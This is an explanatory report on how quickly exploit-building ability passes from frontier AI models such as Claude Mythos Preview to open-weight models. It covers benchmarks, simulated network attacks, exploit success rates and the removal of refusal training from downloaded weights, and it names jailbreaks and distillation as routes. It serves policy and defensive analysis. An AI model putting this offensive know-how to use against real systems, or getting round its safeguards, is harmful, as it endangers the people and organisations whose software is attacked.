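# How quickly attack techniques first shown by frontier AI agents spread to weaker systems

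## What does it mean for an attack technique to spread, and how is the delay measured?

An AI attack technique spreads when weaker models and less skilled people become able to use a method of breaking into computer systems that one of the most capable AI models carried out first. Since spring 2026, the leading models have been able to write working attack programs against widely used software with little or no human help. The companies that build these models can limit who uses them, but they cannot control what other developers train. Defenders can use the time before other models gain the same ability to fix their software. Published figures for this delay vary considerably, partly because studies measure different things.

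### From a flaw to an attack

Nearly every large program contains bugs, which Isosceles' *Exploit Equivalence Classes*, an essay on a security blog, defines as gaps between the programmer's intention and the actual code. Most bugs are only a nuisance. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit, such as code that writes a few bytes past the end of its own block of memory. It is a zero-day while the software's maintainers do not know about it and an N-day after it is disclosed. An N-day remains dangerous on every machine that has not installed the fix. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users.

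A proof of concept is an input that triggers the flaw, often causing only a crash. Writing one already takes skill, because the author has to find the faulty code and work out what sequence of events leads to it. But a crash only confirms that the flaw is real. To gain anything from the flaw, an attacker must make the program fail in a precise way, such as by leaking a memory address or overwriting a value of the attacker's choosing. Security researchers call such a controlled effect a primitive. Isosceles describes an exploit as a collection of primitives combined to make the program do something it should never allow.

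Even then, the attacker may not have got very far. A browser runs each web page's code inside a sandbox, a walled-off area that contains any damage, and an exploit that takes over the inside of the sandbox has still not reached the user's files. An exploit chain combines several flaws or exploits to get through one layer of defence after another. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes such a chain against the Firefox browser. One of its flaws already had a public fix that had not yet shipped to users. The chain did not get past Firefox's other protections until GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, added a separate, unpublished flaw to it.

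*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) shows how steeply the difficulty rises between triggering a flaw and exploiting it. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, gave several of the company's Claude models 18 recent Firefox security fixes, with three tries at each. Claude Opus 4.8 produced a proof of concept for 11 of the flaws and a working exploit for 2. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had announced in April, produced a proof of concept for 14 and a working exploit for 8. Mythos Preview took about 12 minutes to produce its first crash and just under an hour to produce its first exploit. The models were also tested on 21 flaws in the core of Windows, without access to source code. Opus 4.8 caused 15 crashes but never gained full control of the machine, while Mythos Preview caused 18 crashes and gained full control 8 times.

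Those two models would therefore score close together on a benchmark that counts crashes but far apart on one that counts exploits. Lee and Brumley's *ExploitBench* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring how far a model gets towards a full exploit. It uses 41 old flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and checks 16 achievements grouped into five tiers. From lowest to highest, the tiers are reaching the faulty code, triggering the bug, gaining access to memory inside the sandbox, gaining access to memory outside it, and running arbitrary code. Several publicly available models reach the middle tier but struggle to get past it, according to *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a later study that uses the same tiers. A claim that a weaker model "can now exploit" a flaw is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tier the model reached.

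The top tier is still short of a real attack. Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit to them and avoid detection, all of which take time and money.

### Models and the software around them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. They are usually closed, meaning the developer keeps the parameters (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) on its own servers and sells access. This lets the developer guard against misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering and monitoring traffic, and banning accounts.

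An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most of these safeguards no longer work on such a model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that filters, monitoring and bans all require control over access. Anyone who holds the parameters can often reverse the refusal training easily, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Much of the debate about spread therefore concerns open-weight models, although a "weaker system" can also be a smaller closed model, or a person of modest skill working with either kind of model.

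A model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps using tools such as a command line, where it issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. The harness is the software around the model that gives it those tools, along with instructions, memory and the chance to retry. Harnesses matter when dating a technique's spread, because the same model can fail in one harness and succeed in another. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, only one model besides Mythos Preview had reached the top tier in the *ExploitBench* results. That model did so on 2 of the 41 flaws, and only inside a proprietary harness.

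Elicitation, the work of getting the most out of a model, includes prompting, tools, repeated attempts and fine-tuning (further training on a narrow kind of task). Testers who put little effort into elicitation will date a weaker model's first success too late. AISI acknowledges that its setup probably slightly understates what open-weight models can do for this reason.

### Exploits, techniques and capabilities

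A finished exploit is a file that an attacker can copy in seconds and may be able to use without understanding how it works, so very little besides secrecy slows its spread. It also stops being useful sooner than anything else an attacker might obtain, because it works only on certain versions of a program and fails on each machine that installs the fix. For the Firefox flaws in the study by Xiao and colleagues, a median of 19 days passed between the public fix and the release that included it.

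A technique is a method for using some kind of flaw to gain some kind of control. It remains useful after the flaw it was first used on is fixed, but adapting it to each new target takes skill. Cheng and colleagues describe a V8 flaw for which the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Seunghyun Lee, one of the creators of *ExploitBench*, had once discussed a more reliable plan with the author of an earlier exploit, but they dropped it as too complicated. Mythos Preview carried out the same plan with no published description to follow. Anyone who tries it now knows that it works, which Lee did not. A technique therefore probably spreads more slowly than a file, but much faster than the ability to invent it.

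The ability to find such methods unaided is a general capability. Because nobody can write it down and pass it on, a developer has to train it into a model, which takes months and a great deal of computing power, unless it emerges as a by-product of general gains in reasoning and coding. AISI has suggested that offensive skill may be emerging as such a by-product, a point that *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) discusses in a critique of restrictions on single models. Of the three, a capability is the slowest to spread and the most dangerous once it has spread, because a model that has it can keep looking for new flaws even after defenders patch every one it has found.

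It matters which of these a company or government hopes to delay by holding a model back. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* grants that restrictions delay specific exploit chains for specific products, but argues that they cause less delay at the level the policy debate is about. That seems right as a general tendency, though the order can reverse. If the discoverer of a technique keeps it secret, a rival model with the general capability may rediscover it before any description gets out.

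### Which dates to count from, and to

The delay can be measured from at least three defensible starting points: the first demonstration inside the laboratory, the public announcement, and general access, when any paying customer can use the model. Outsiders usually learn about the first demonstration late or never. The three can be months apart. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but then gave it only to trusted defenders.

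A single model name may refer to more than one version. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that published scores for Mythos Preview came from two versions, an early internal checkpoint and the much stronger version given to partners in April. Some people who saw no lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had been looking at the early checkpoint's scores.

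Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, proposes recording four dates for each weaker model: when it is announced, when hosted access starts, when its weights are published, and when a given kind of user has it running. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 became downloadable 264 days after its announcement. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, took eleven days, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it, so the fourth date comes much later for most people. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

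The choice of end date affects the measured delay even more. The end date can be when a weaker system first succeeds with the technique, when it succeeds reliably, when a novice succeeds cheaply, or when someone uses the technique in a real attack.

A model's first success with a technique can be rare and limited to test conditions. Early in 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws into exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and the exploit the company described worked only in a test environment without some of a modern browser's protections. Even a strong model can succeed once without succeeding reliably. In the Firefox test, Mythos Preview produced at least one proof of concept for 14 of the 18 flaws within three tries, but when Xiao and colleagues ran 50 trials per flaw, it succeeded every time on only 7.

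Cost falls in a similar way after the first success. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on their Firefox research, including the offline environment and preliminary tests. After that, a successful attack on each new version cost about $1,000. A novice could not have done the preparation but might well manage the later attacks if given the setup. Use in real attacks is the most important end date for measuring the delay and the hardest to observe, because attackers do not publish their methods and victims often cannot tell whether an AI model was involved.

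### Three lags

These dates give three measures. The capability lag is the time from when a frontier model first reaches a given score to when a weaker or open-weight model first does. The reproduction lag is the time from the first demonstration of a specific technique to the first time a weaker system repeats it. The adoption lag is the time between a technique becoming reproducible and its use in real attacks.

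The capability lag is the easiest to measure, because it needs only test scores and release dates, and most published figures are of this kind. The result still depends on the test. AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, but matched one from nearly seven months earlier on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing multi-step attacks. A lag between release dates also leaves out any time the frontier model spent in its laboratory before release. Commey warns against reading such a figure as the time until an attacker has a usable substitute, or until an attack happens, since benchmark scores cover only the first step of that process.

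An invented case shows how far the numbers can move. Suppose that a closed model, A, first carries out a new technique in an internal test on 12 January 2030. Its developer announces the result on 6 April and opens the model to all customers on 1 July. On 3 August a research team gets an open-weight model, B, to repeat the technique once in fifty tries. By 20 October B succeeds nearly every time in a better harness. On 15 January 2031 a student with no security training does it for $50, and on 10 March investigators find the technique in a real break-in. The delay in days is then:

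| Clock stops at | From internal test | From announcement | From general access |
|---|---|---|---|
| First success by B | 203 | 119 | 33 |
| Reliable success | 281 | 197 | 111 |
| Cheap success by a novice | 368 | 284 | 198 |
| Real attack | 422 | 338 | 252 |

Depending on the start and end points chosen, the technique took anywhere from under five weeks to nearly fourteen months to spread. The reproduction lag is 203 days counted from the internal test, or 119 days counted from the announcement, when outsiders could first have known about the technique. The adoption lag is 219 days, or 141 if a technique counts as reproducible only once it works reliably. Suppose no open-weight model matches A's overall benchmark score until 5 December 2030. The capability lag, counted from A's general release, is then 157 days, and B repeated the technique four months before any open-weight model matched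 A's overall score. The lags can change independently, since a good published description can shorten the reproduction lag without changing the capability lag.

### The routes

Techniques and capabilities can reach weaker systems and less skilled people by five main routes. Another developer can independently train a model to have the same skill. Axios reports that Z.ai did this partly by letting GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. A published account, such as a research write-up or the security fix itself, can supply an idea that a weaker model would not have found. Developers can also use distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Better tools, more attempts and fine-tuning can improve the results people get from a model they already have. Finally, a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should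 prevent, lets an attacker use the stronger model itself.

When several routes are open, the fastest one sets the delay. In Commey's formula, which also counts theft of the weights as a route, the separate routes would take times *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, and an attacker gets the capability after the shortest of them. If each route also has a constant chance of succeeding in any given month, independently of the others, their monthly rates add. For example, if one route would take twelve months on average and another six, their rates of 1/12 and 1/6 sum to 1/4, so the average wait is four months. Blocking the slower route would lengthen that wait to six months, while blocking the faster one would lengthen it to twelve. Real routes are not independent, since a single detailed publication could help both a rival's training team and a lone attacker with a better harness in the same week.

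## How far behind are open-weight models on cyber tasks?

The best open-weight models of 2026 have performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Two government institutes and two research groups have published estimates in that range, using different tasks and statistics. A small difference in a score can change the estimated lag by months, so the agreement is less solid than it looks.

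### Calculating the lag

An open-weight model's capability lag on a test is how long it came out after the first closed model to score at least as high. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. If the first closed model to match its score was Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, the lag is 131 days, or 4.3 months.

This rule counts only scores that open-weight models have already matched. It leaves out scores that only closed models have reached, because nobody knows yet how long open-weight models will take to match them. The rule therefore usually underestimates the lag.

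The lag also changes in jumps because closed models are released one at a time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI combines many benchmarks of general ability into one score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.5 and came out five months earlier, so the lag is at least five months. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 would have matched it, and the lag would be more than eight months. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. Part of that uncertainty probably affects all models alike and cancels out when they are compared, but 1.6 points is still a small margin for a three-month difference in the estimated lag.

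### One scale for different tests

Testers rarely give every model the same tasks, because they retire benchmarks that have become too easy and new ones come too late for models no longer in use. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, can still compare the models by estimating each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses the simplest version. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the recorded successes and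 failures.

CAISI's charts use a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has even odds on a task, a model 400 points stronger has odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance. The method can compare two models that never attempted the same task, as long as other models attempted both sets of tasks. It can also estimate missing scores. CAISI gave DeepSeek's V4-Pro only part of a set of hacking challenges and estimated that it would score 32% on the whole set.

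This measure is convenient, but it reduces each model to a single number. A model that is excellent at short tasks and poor at long ones gets a middling score, so its measured lag depends on how many tasks of each kind the testers happened to include.

### What a lag means in capability

A lag in months does not measure how much weaker the later model is. Researchers often measure that with the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. To estimate each model's time horizon, researchers fit a curve of its success rate against task length.

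Suppose the leading model's horizon doubles every *D* months, and an open-weight model has the horizon the leader had *L* months earlier. The leader's horizon is then 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long as the open-weight model's. With a lag of six months and a doubling time of four, the ratio is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. When the leader can manage fourteen-hour tasks, the open-weight model can manage tasks of about five hours.

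AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can handle doubled every 4.1 to 5.0 months before Claude Mythos Preview, depending on which single model it left out of its data. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for models since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At these rates, a lag of four to seven months would mean that the leading closed model can handle tasks 1.6 to 3.3 times as long as the best open-weight model can.

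A shorter lag does not always mean a smaller difference in capability. If the lag fell from eight months to six while the doubling time fell from eight months to four, the ratio would rise from 2 to 2.8. The formula also assumes steady growth, so it can be badly wrong just after a leading model makes a sudden jump.

### Results on separate tasks

AISI gave models 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw, breaking a cipher or working out what a program does without its source code. It rated 18 as suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write.

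GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI's closest matches stayed the same when it ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, so a low token limit does not seem to explain the result. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reads AISI's chart as placing V4-Pro between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Opus 4.5, from November. On that reading, if developers had released models continuously, closed models could have passed V4-Pro's level at any time in those three months, so the lag is at least five months.

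CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on cyber ability. One of CAISI's tests, CTF-Archive, has 285 hard "capture the flag" challenges, which require breaking into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve a hidden string. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of them, against 48% for Claude Opus 4.8, 66% for Mythos Preview and 70% for GPT-5.5. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, then checked the set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. That rules out a faulty installation, the most obvious way to underrate an open-weight model.

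Lyptus used time horizons to measure the lag and found that it was 5.7 months for GLM-5, which Z.ai released in February 2026. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* reports that the researchers built a set of 291 tasks and that ten security professionals helped estimate how long each would take a person. The tasks ranged from terminal commands that take seconds to challenges that take most of a working day. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of just over three hours. The lag happens to equal the study's doubling time for horizons, so on that trend GLM-5 could handle tasks half as long as the leading models could.

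Those horizons depend heavily on how many tokens the models may use. The three-hour figure came from a limit of two million tokens per task. agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that when the researchers gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed, its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress, more than the entire lag. Giving the closed model a higher token limit than the open one could have tripled the apparent gap.

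Horizons from different studies are even harder to compare. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters and Payne, 2025) notes that Peters's measurements in June 2025 gave the best models a horizon of six minutes, doubling about every five months. At that rate, the horizon would take five doublings, or about two years, to reach three hours, but Lyptus reported that figure less than a year later. Much of the difference must come from method, since Peters allowed each model only one attempt per task. A lag is more trustworthy than a horizon here because it compares models within one study.

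### The Last Ones

An attack involves more than solving separate puzzles. AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in sequence to take over the network. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

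Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of AISI's results, reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6 came next, averaging 16 steps.

GLM-5.2 reached about step 11 on average. It got to step 7 slightly more efficiently than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. AISI therefore matched it to Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the strongest closed model even when it came out. By the definition of lag used here, V4-Pro was at least seven months behind. AISI's headline range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 well but understates V4-Pro's lag.

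An open-weight model finished the range soon afterwards. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, and it completed all 32 steps in 1 of 10 attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The four models that had done so before were all closed. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights only after the test (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, so open-weight models were 100 days behind by first completion. The lag in average progress is less clear. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, one more than Opus 4.6. Applied strictly, the formula excludes Opus 4.6 and again gives 100 days from Mythos Preview. With ten attempts per model, however, a one-step difference could reasonably count as a tie, which would make the lag 161 days, counted from Opus 4.6.

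One completion in ten attempts is also weak evidence of how often Kimi K3 would succeed. A model with a true success rate of 30% would still finish at most once in about 15% of such tests. But Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, well below Mythos Preview's 22 and the 28.5 that the strongest American models averaged by July. Those models finished the range in six or seven of ten attempts.

UK AISI / CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it a way in. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers made sure it can be completed. A real company might differ in all three respects, so the result probably overstates what Kimi K3 could do there. The estimate of how far Kimi K3 lags behind closed models may be less distorted, because those models faced the same easy conditions.

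GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, did better than GLM-5.2 on a separate set of long attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by Irregular, an AI security research firm. That was Irregular's strongest result for an openly available model, but the leading closed models did better.

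### Cyber skill and general ability

Epoch AI also has an index that measures only cyber ability, the Cyber ECI. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open-weight model on this index, and that closed frontier models had reached the same score six to seven months earlier.

The published cyber estimates, with the two readings of Kimi K3's result, are:

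| Measured by | Test | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research | Time horizons | GLM-5 | 5.7 |
| AISI | 70 narrow tasks | V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI | The Last Ones | V4-Pro | At least 7 |
| AISI | 70 narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | Combined cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| UK AISI / CAISI | The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 3 to 5 |
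| Barry | Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Estimates of the gap in general ability are shorter. Epoch AI's *Open weights vs closed weights models* put the average gap at three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI raised that to four in May 2026. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December.

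By Epoch's figures, open-weight developers are further behind on hacking than on AI in general. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. The model's overall ability matched that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but its cyber ability matched that of Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. The two organisations could both be right, because they assessed different models in different months and their general indices contain different benchmarks. But their disagreement makes it unsafe to estimate the cyber lag by adjusting the general lag by a fixed number of months.

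These figures are all for the strongest open-weight models, which few people have the hardware to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the general performance of the frontier within a year or less. If that also holds for cyber tasks, an attacker with a good home computer would wait perhaps half a year longer than one who can rent a cluster. That is far from certain, because long attacks require a model to keep track of far more material than most benchmark questions do, and small models may be worse at this.

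### Why the estimates disagree

The measured gap depends heavily on whether the test is public. Developers can train on a public benchmark, either deliberately or because its questions and answers appear in text from the internet. Across 17 mostly general benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. The model scored 75% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, against 87% for Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, it scored 42% against 61%. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a test CAISI had written itself. Private tests can also exaggerate the gap, because testers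 who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the developer's own service and use another company's copy of an open-weight model, which may run slightly worse. AISI did not use the developers' services for the open-weight models it tested, but its agreement with CAISI on GLM-5.2 suggests that this had little effect on its results.

There is weaker evidence that cyber tests share the problem. AISI's narrow tasks come from its own suite, and they showed the same four-month lag for GLM-5.2 as CAISI's public cyber benchmarks. The Last Ones is private and shows a longer lag, but it is also a much longer task, so we can't tell whether its privacy or its length is responsible.

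A test can also become too easy to separate the models. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's scores on CyberGym, a public benchmark that tests whether models can find and trigger flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%, which would make its lag zero. On *ExploitBench*, where models must also build an exploit, GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5.

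Long attacks turn small differences in reliability into large differences in success. A model that completes each step of a 32-step attack with 98% reliability finishes the whole attack about 52% of the time, while a model with 95% reliability finishes only 19% of the time. But this alone would not lengthen the lag in months, because an older closed model with the same reliability would fail just as often. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but fell five steps short of it on The Last Ones, so it seems to be worse at sustained work than a closed model with similar technical skill. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives some support for this, since the model did best on the firm's short, self-contained tasks and less well on multi-stage scenarios and open-ended research. AISI is more cautious, since it cannot tell from the record of an attempt whether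 a model stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it lost track of what it was doing. It also gives its range results less weight because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

Testers also put only moderate effort into getting the best out of each model. CAISI used a standard harness for all models and switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American ones so that refusals would not lower their scores. AISI gave each model the same number of tokens, but open-weight models cost much less per token, so an attacker with a fixed budget could run them for longer. Their practical lag may therefore be somewhat shorter than the measured lag.

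On the other hand, the published lags leave out the time that closed models spend in the laboratory before release, which makes the gap look smaller. The lags also depend on the starting date. The 100 days for Kimi K3 run from the announcement of Mythos Preview, which ordinary customers could not use. GPT-5.5, which they could use from 23 April, also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. Counting from that date, Kimi K3 was 84 days behind. If closed developers start to hold their models back for longer before announcing them, the measured lag will shrink even if open-weight developers have not caught up.

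### Is the gap narrowing?

The gap between open-weight and frontier models on cyber tasks probably narrowed between 2025 and the middle of 2026. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for the two it tested in 2026. This comparison is the best evidence because the same institute tested both groups. *Sovereign by necessity?*, an August 2026 paper on national AI policy, reached a similar view from the Kimi K3 results and calls the remaining gap "real but narrowing".

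The evidence that the lag has shrunk is still fairly weak. The two ranges overlap, the 2025 figures come from internal tests that AISI has not published in detail, and V4-Pro's lag of at least seven months on The Last Ones would have been unremarkable in 2025. Most of the improvement comes from one model, GLM-5.2. Both of the open-weight models that AISI tested were also catching up with closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match those jumps as quickly.

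Evidence from after the jump is mixed. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones within about three months of Mythos Preview, but far less reliably than the best closed models of the same month. Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, which is at the upper end of AISI's range, even though Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI had judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. This does not show that the gap has widened again, because the Cyber ECI and AISI's tasks differ. But it does make continued narrowing hard to argue for, and a lag of roughly four to seven months with no clear trend fits the 2026 results better. The lag on Epoch's general index shows no sign of narrowing either, as it went from three months to four.

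Some developers may now be letting the cyber gap grow on purpose. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related material from the model's training text and practice environments while keeping general coding skills. The company aims not to advance the frontier of cyber capability with open weights, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). If offensive skill comes partly from coding skill, as AISI has suggested, removing that material will weaken the model's hacking without eliminating it. Moonshot's models could then fall further behind on cyber tasks while staying about three months behind in general, and the open-weight cyber frontier would depend on developers such as Z.ai that have not made the same choice.

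## How long did exploit building take to pass from Claude Mythos Preview to an open-weight model?

Exploit building took between four and five months to pass from Claude Mythos Preview to a model that anyone could download. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days later, and published its weights about two weeks after that. These dates are reasonably firm, but it is less clear how fully GLM-5.3 had caught up by then, because few tests compared both models on the same tasks and their results conflict.

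### What Mythos Preview could do in spring 2026

Before April, Anthropic's models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6's success rate at building exploits unaided was generally close to zero. Mythos Preview could turn a flaw into a set of primitives and combine them into a complete attack. Cheng and colleagues say this ability worried Anthropic most in internal testing. Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence and agreed that the jump in exploit building was large.

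The most detailed measurements come from the study Xiao and colleagues published on 8 June, which tested Claude models on 18 Firefox fixes and 21 Windows fixes. The study concerned N-days, flaws that an attacker can roughly locate from the fix. For Firefox, each model received the published code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and two copies of the browser's JavaScript engine, one with the flaw and one without. The researchers removed the test Mozilla's developers had written for the flaw because it would have revealed the answer. The models had no internet access and could use up to three million tokens per attempt. An exploit counted only if it read a random secret from a file that JavaScript code should not be able to reach, and if it failed on the fixed copy.

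Mythos Preview produced 13 of its 14 proofs of concept within 40 minutes, about half the time Claude Opus 4.8 needed for 11. Mythos Preview's eight exploits took about 12 hours. These times count only the fastest of three attempts at each flaw. The attempts must have run in parallel, because 13 proofs of concept that took at least 12 minutes each could not otherwise fit into 40 minutes. An attacker who worked through the flaws one at a time would need much longer, but a paying customer can run many copies at once.

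Windows is harder because Microsoft does not publish its source code. The models had to work from the old and new versions of the program, automatically reconstructed code, a list of changed functions, and Microsoft's short public notice about each flaw. All 21 flaws could let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Mythos Preview caused its first crash after 31 minutes and all 18 of its crashes within six hours, for about $2,200. The eight complete takeovers cost $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview crashed the system with 13 of those 14. It gained full control through one that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely".

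The Windows results are better evidence than the Firefox results. Microsoft disclosed all of the Windows flaws after the models' training data ended, so no model could have read about them beforehand. The study does not establish this for the Firefox flaws. The Firefox test also ran the JavaScript engine outside the browser, so a working exploit would still have had to escape the browser's sandbox before it could harm anyone.

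With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 built two Firefox exploits, and Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 built one each. On Windows, Opus 4.8 came close several times, building most of the pieces of an attack but failing to join them. Mythos Preview was therefore not the first model to turn a Firefox fix into an exploit, and if a single success were enough, the timing would start with Opus 4.6 on 5 February. But the spread of Mythos Preview's ability is more useful to time, because it could build Firefox exploits often and it completed a Windows attack, which none of the other Claude models managed even once.

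The jump was smaller for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, than for Windows, where the difference was eight takeovers versus none. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on stealing funds from smart contracts in simulation. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best Claude model.

### Putting the models on one scale

Anthropic's June study included no open-weight models, so the comparison requires a benchmark that other people could run. *ExploitBench* is the most useful one. For each of its 41 V8 flaws, a model gets a short description, the code change that fixed the flaw, the full source code and several ready-made builds. It then has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one action. Lee and Brumley limited turns instead of money or hours so that a slow or expensive provider would not lower a model's score.

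The flaws are old, but exploiting them is still a serious test. All of V8's normal protections stay on, and Google has offered $10,000 to the first person who exploits any one of these flaws in the version of V8 then in use. Programs grade the exploits using an unmodified copy of V8 and random values that change on every run, so a model cannot pass by guessing the correct output and printing it.

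In May, *ExploitBench* found that eight publicly available models could nearly always reach the faulty code and could often crash the engine. Of these, only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got beyond V8's internal sandbox, and on only one flaw. Mythos Preview ran code of its choice on 18 of the 41 flaws. Cheng and colleagues counted 21 after adding a second set of runs, in which the harness warned the model when it was running low on turns and urged it to continue if it stopped too early. Anthropic ran these tests and gave the complete records to the benchmark's creators, who checked them.

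Two months later, the best open-weight models were still far below this level. UK AISI / CAISI reported on 23 July that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 24% and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32%. Kimi K3 achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading closed models averaged 20.

Kimi K3 scored 32% without one complete exploit, so the score must give credit for partial progress. Of the 16 achievements, two are for reaching the faulty code, three for triggering the flaw, four for gaining access to memory inside the sandbox, five for getting outside it, and two for taking control. If they all count equally, Kimi K3's result looks much like that of a model that crashed V8 with every flaw but never got any further, which would score 5/16, or 31%.

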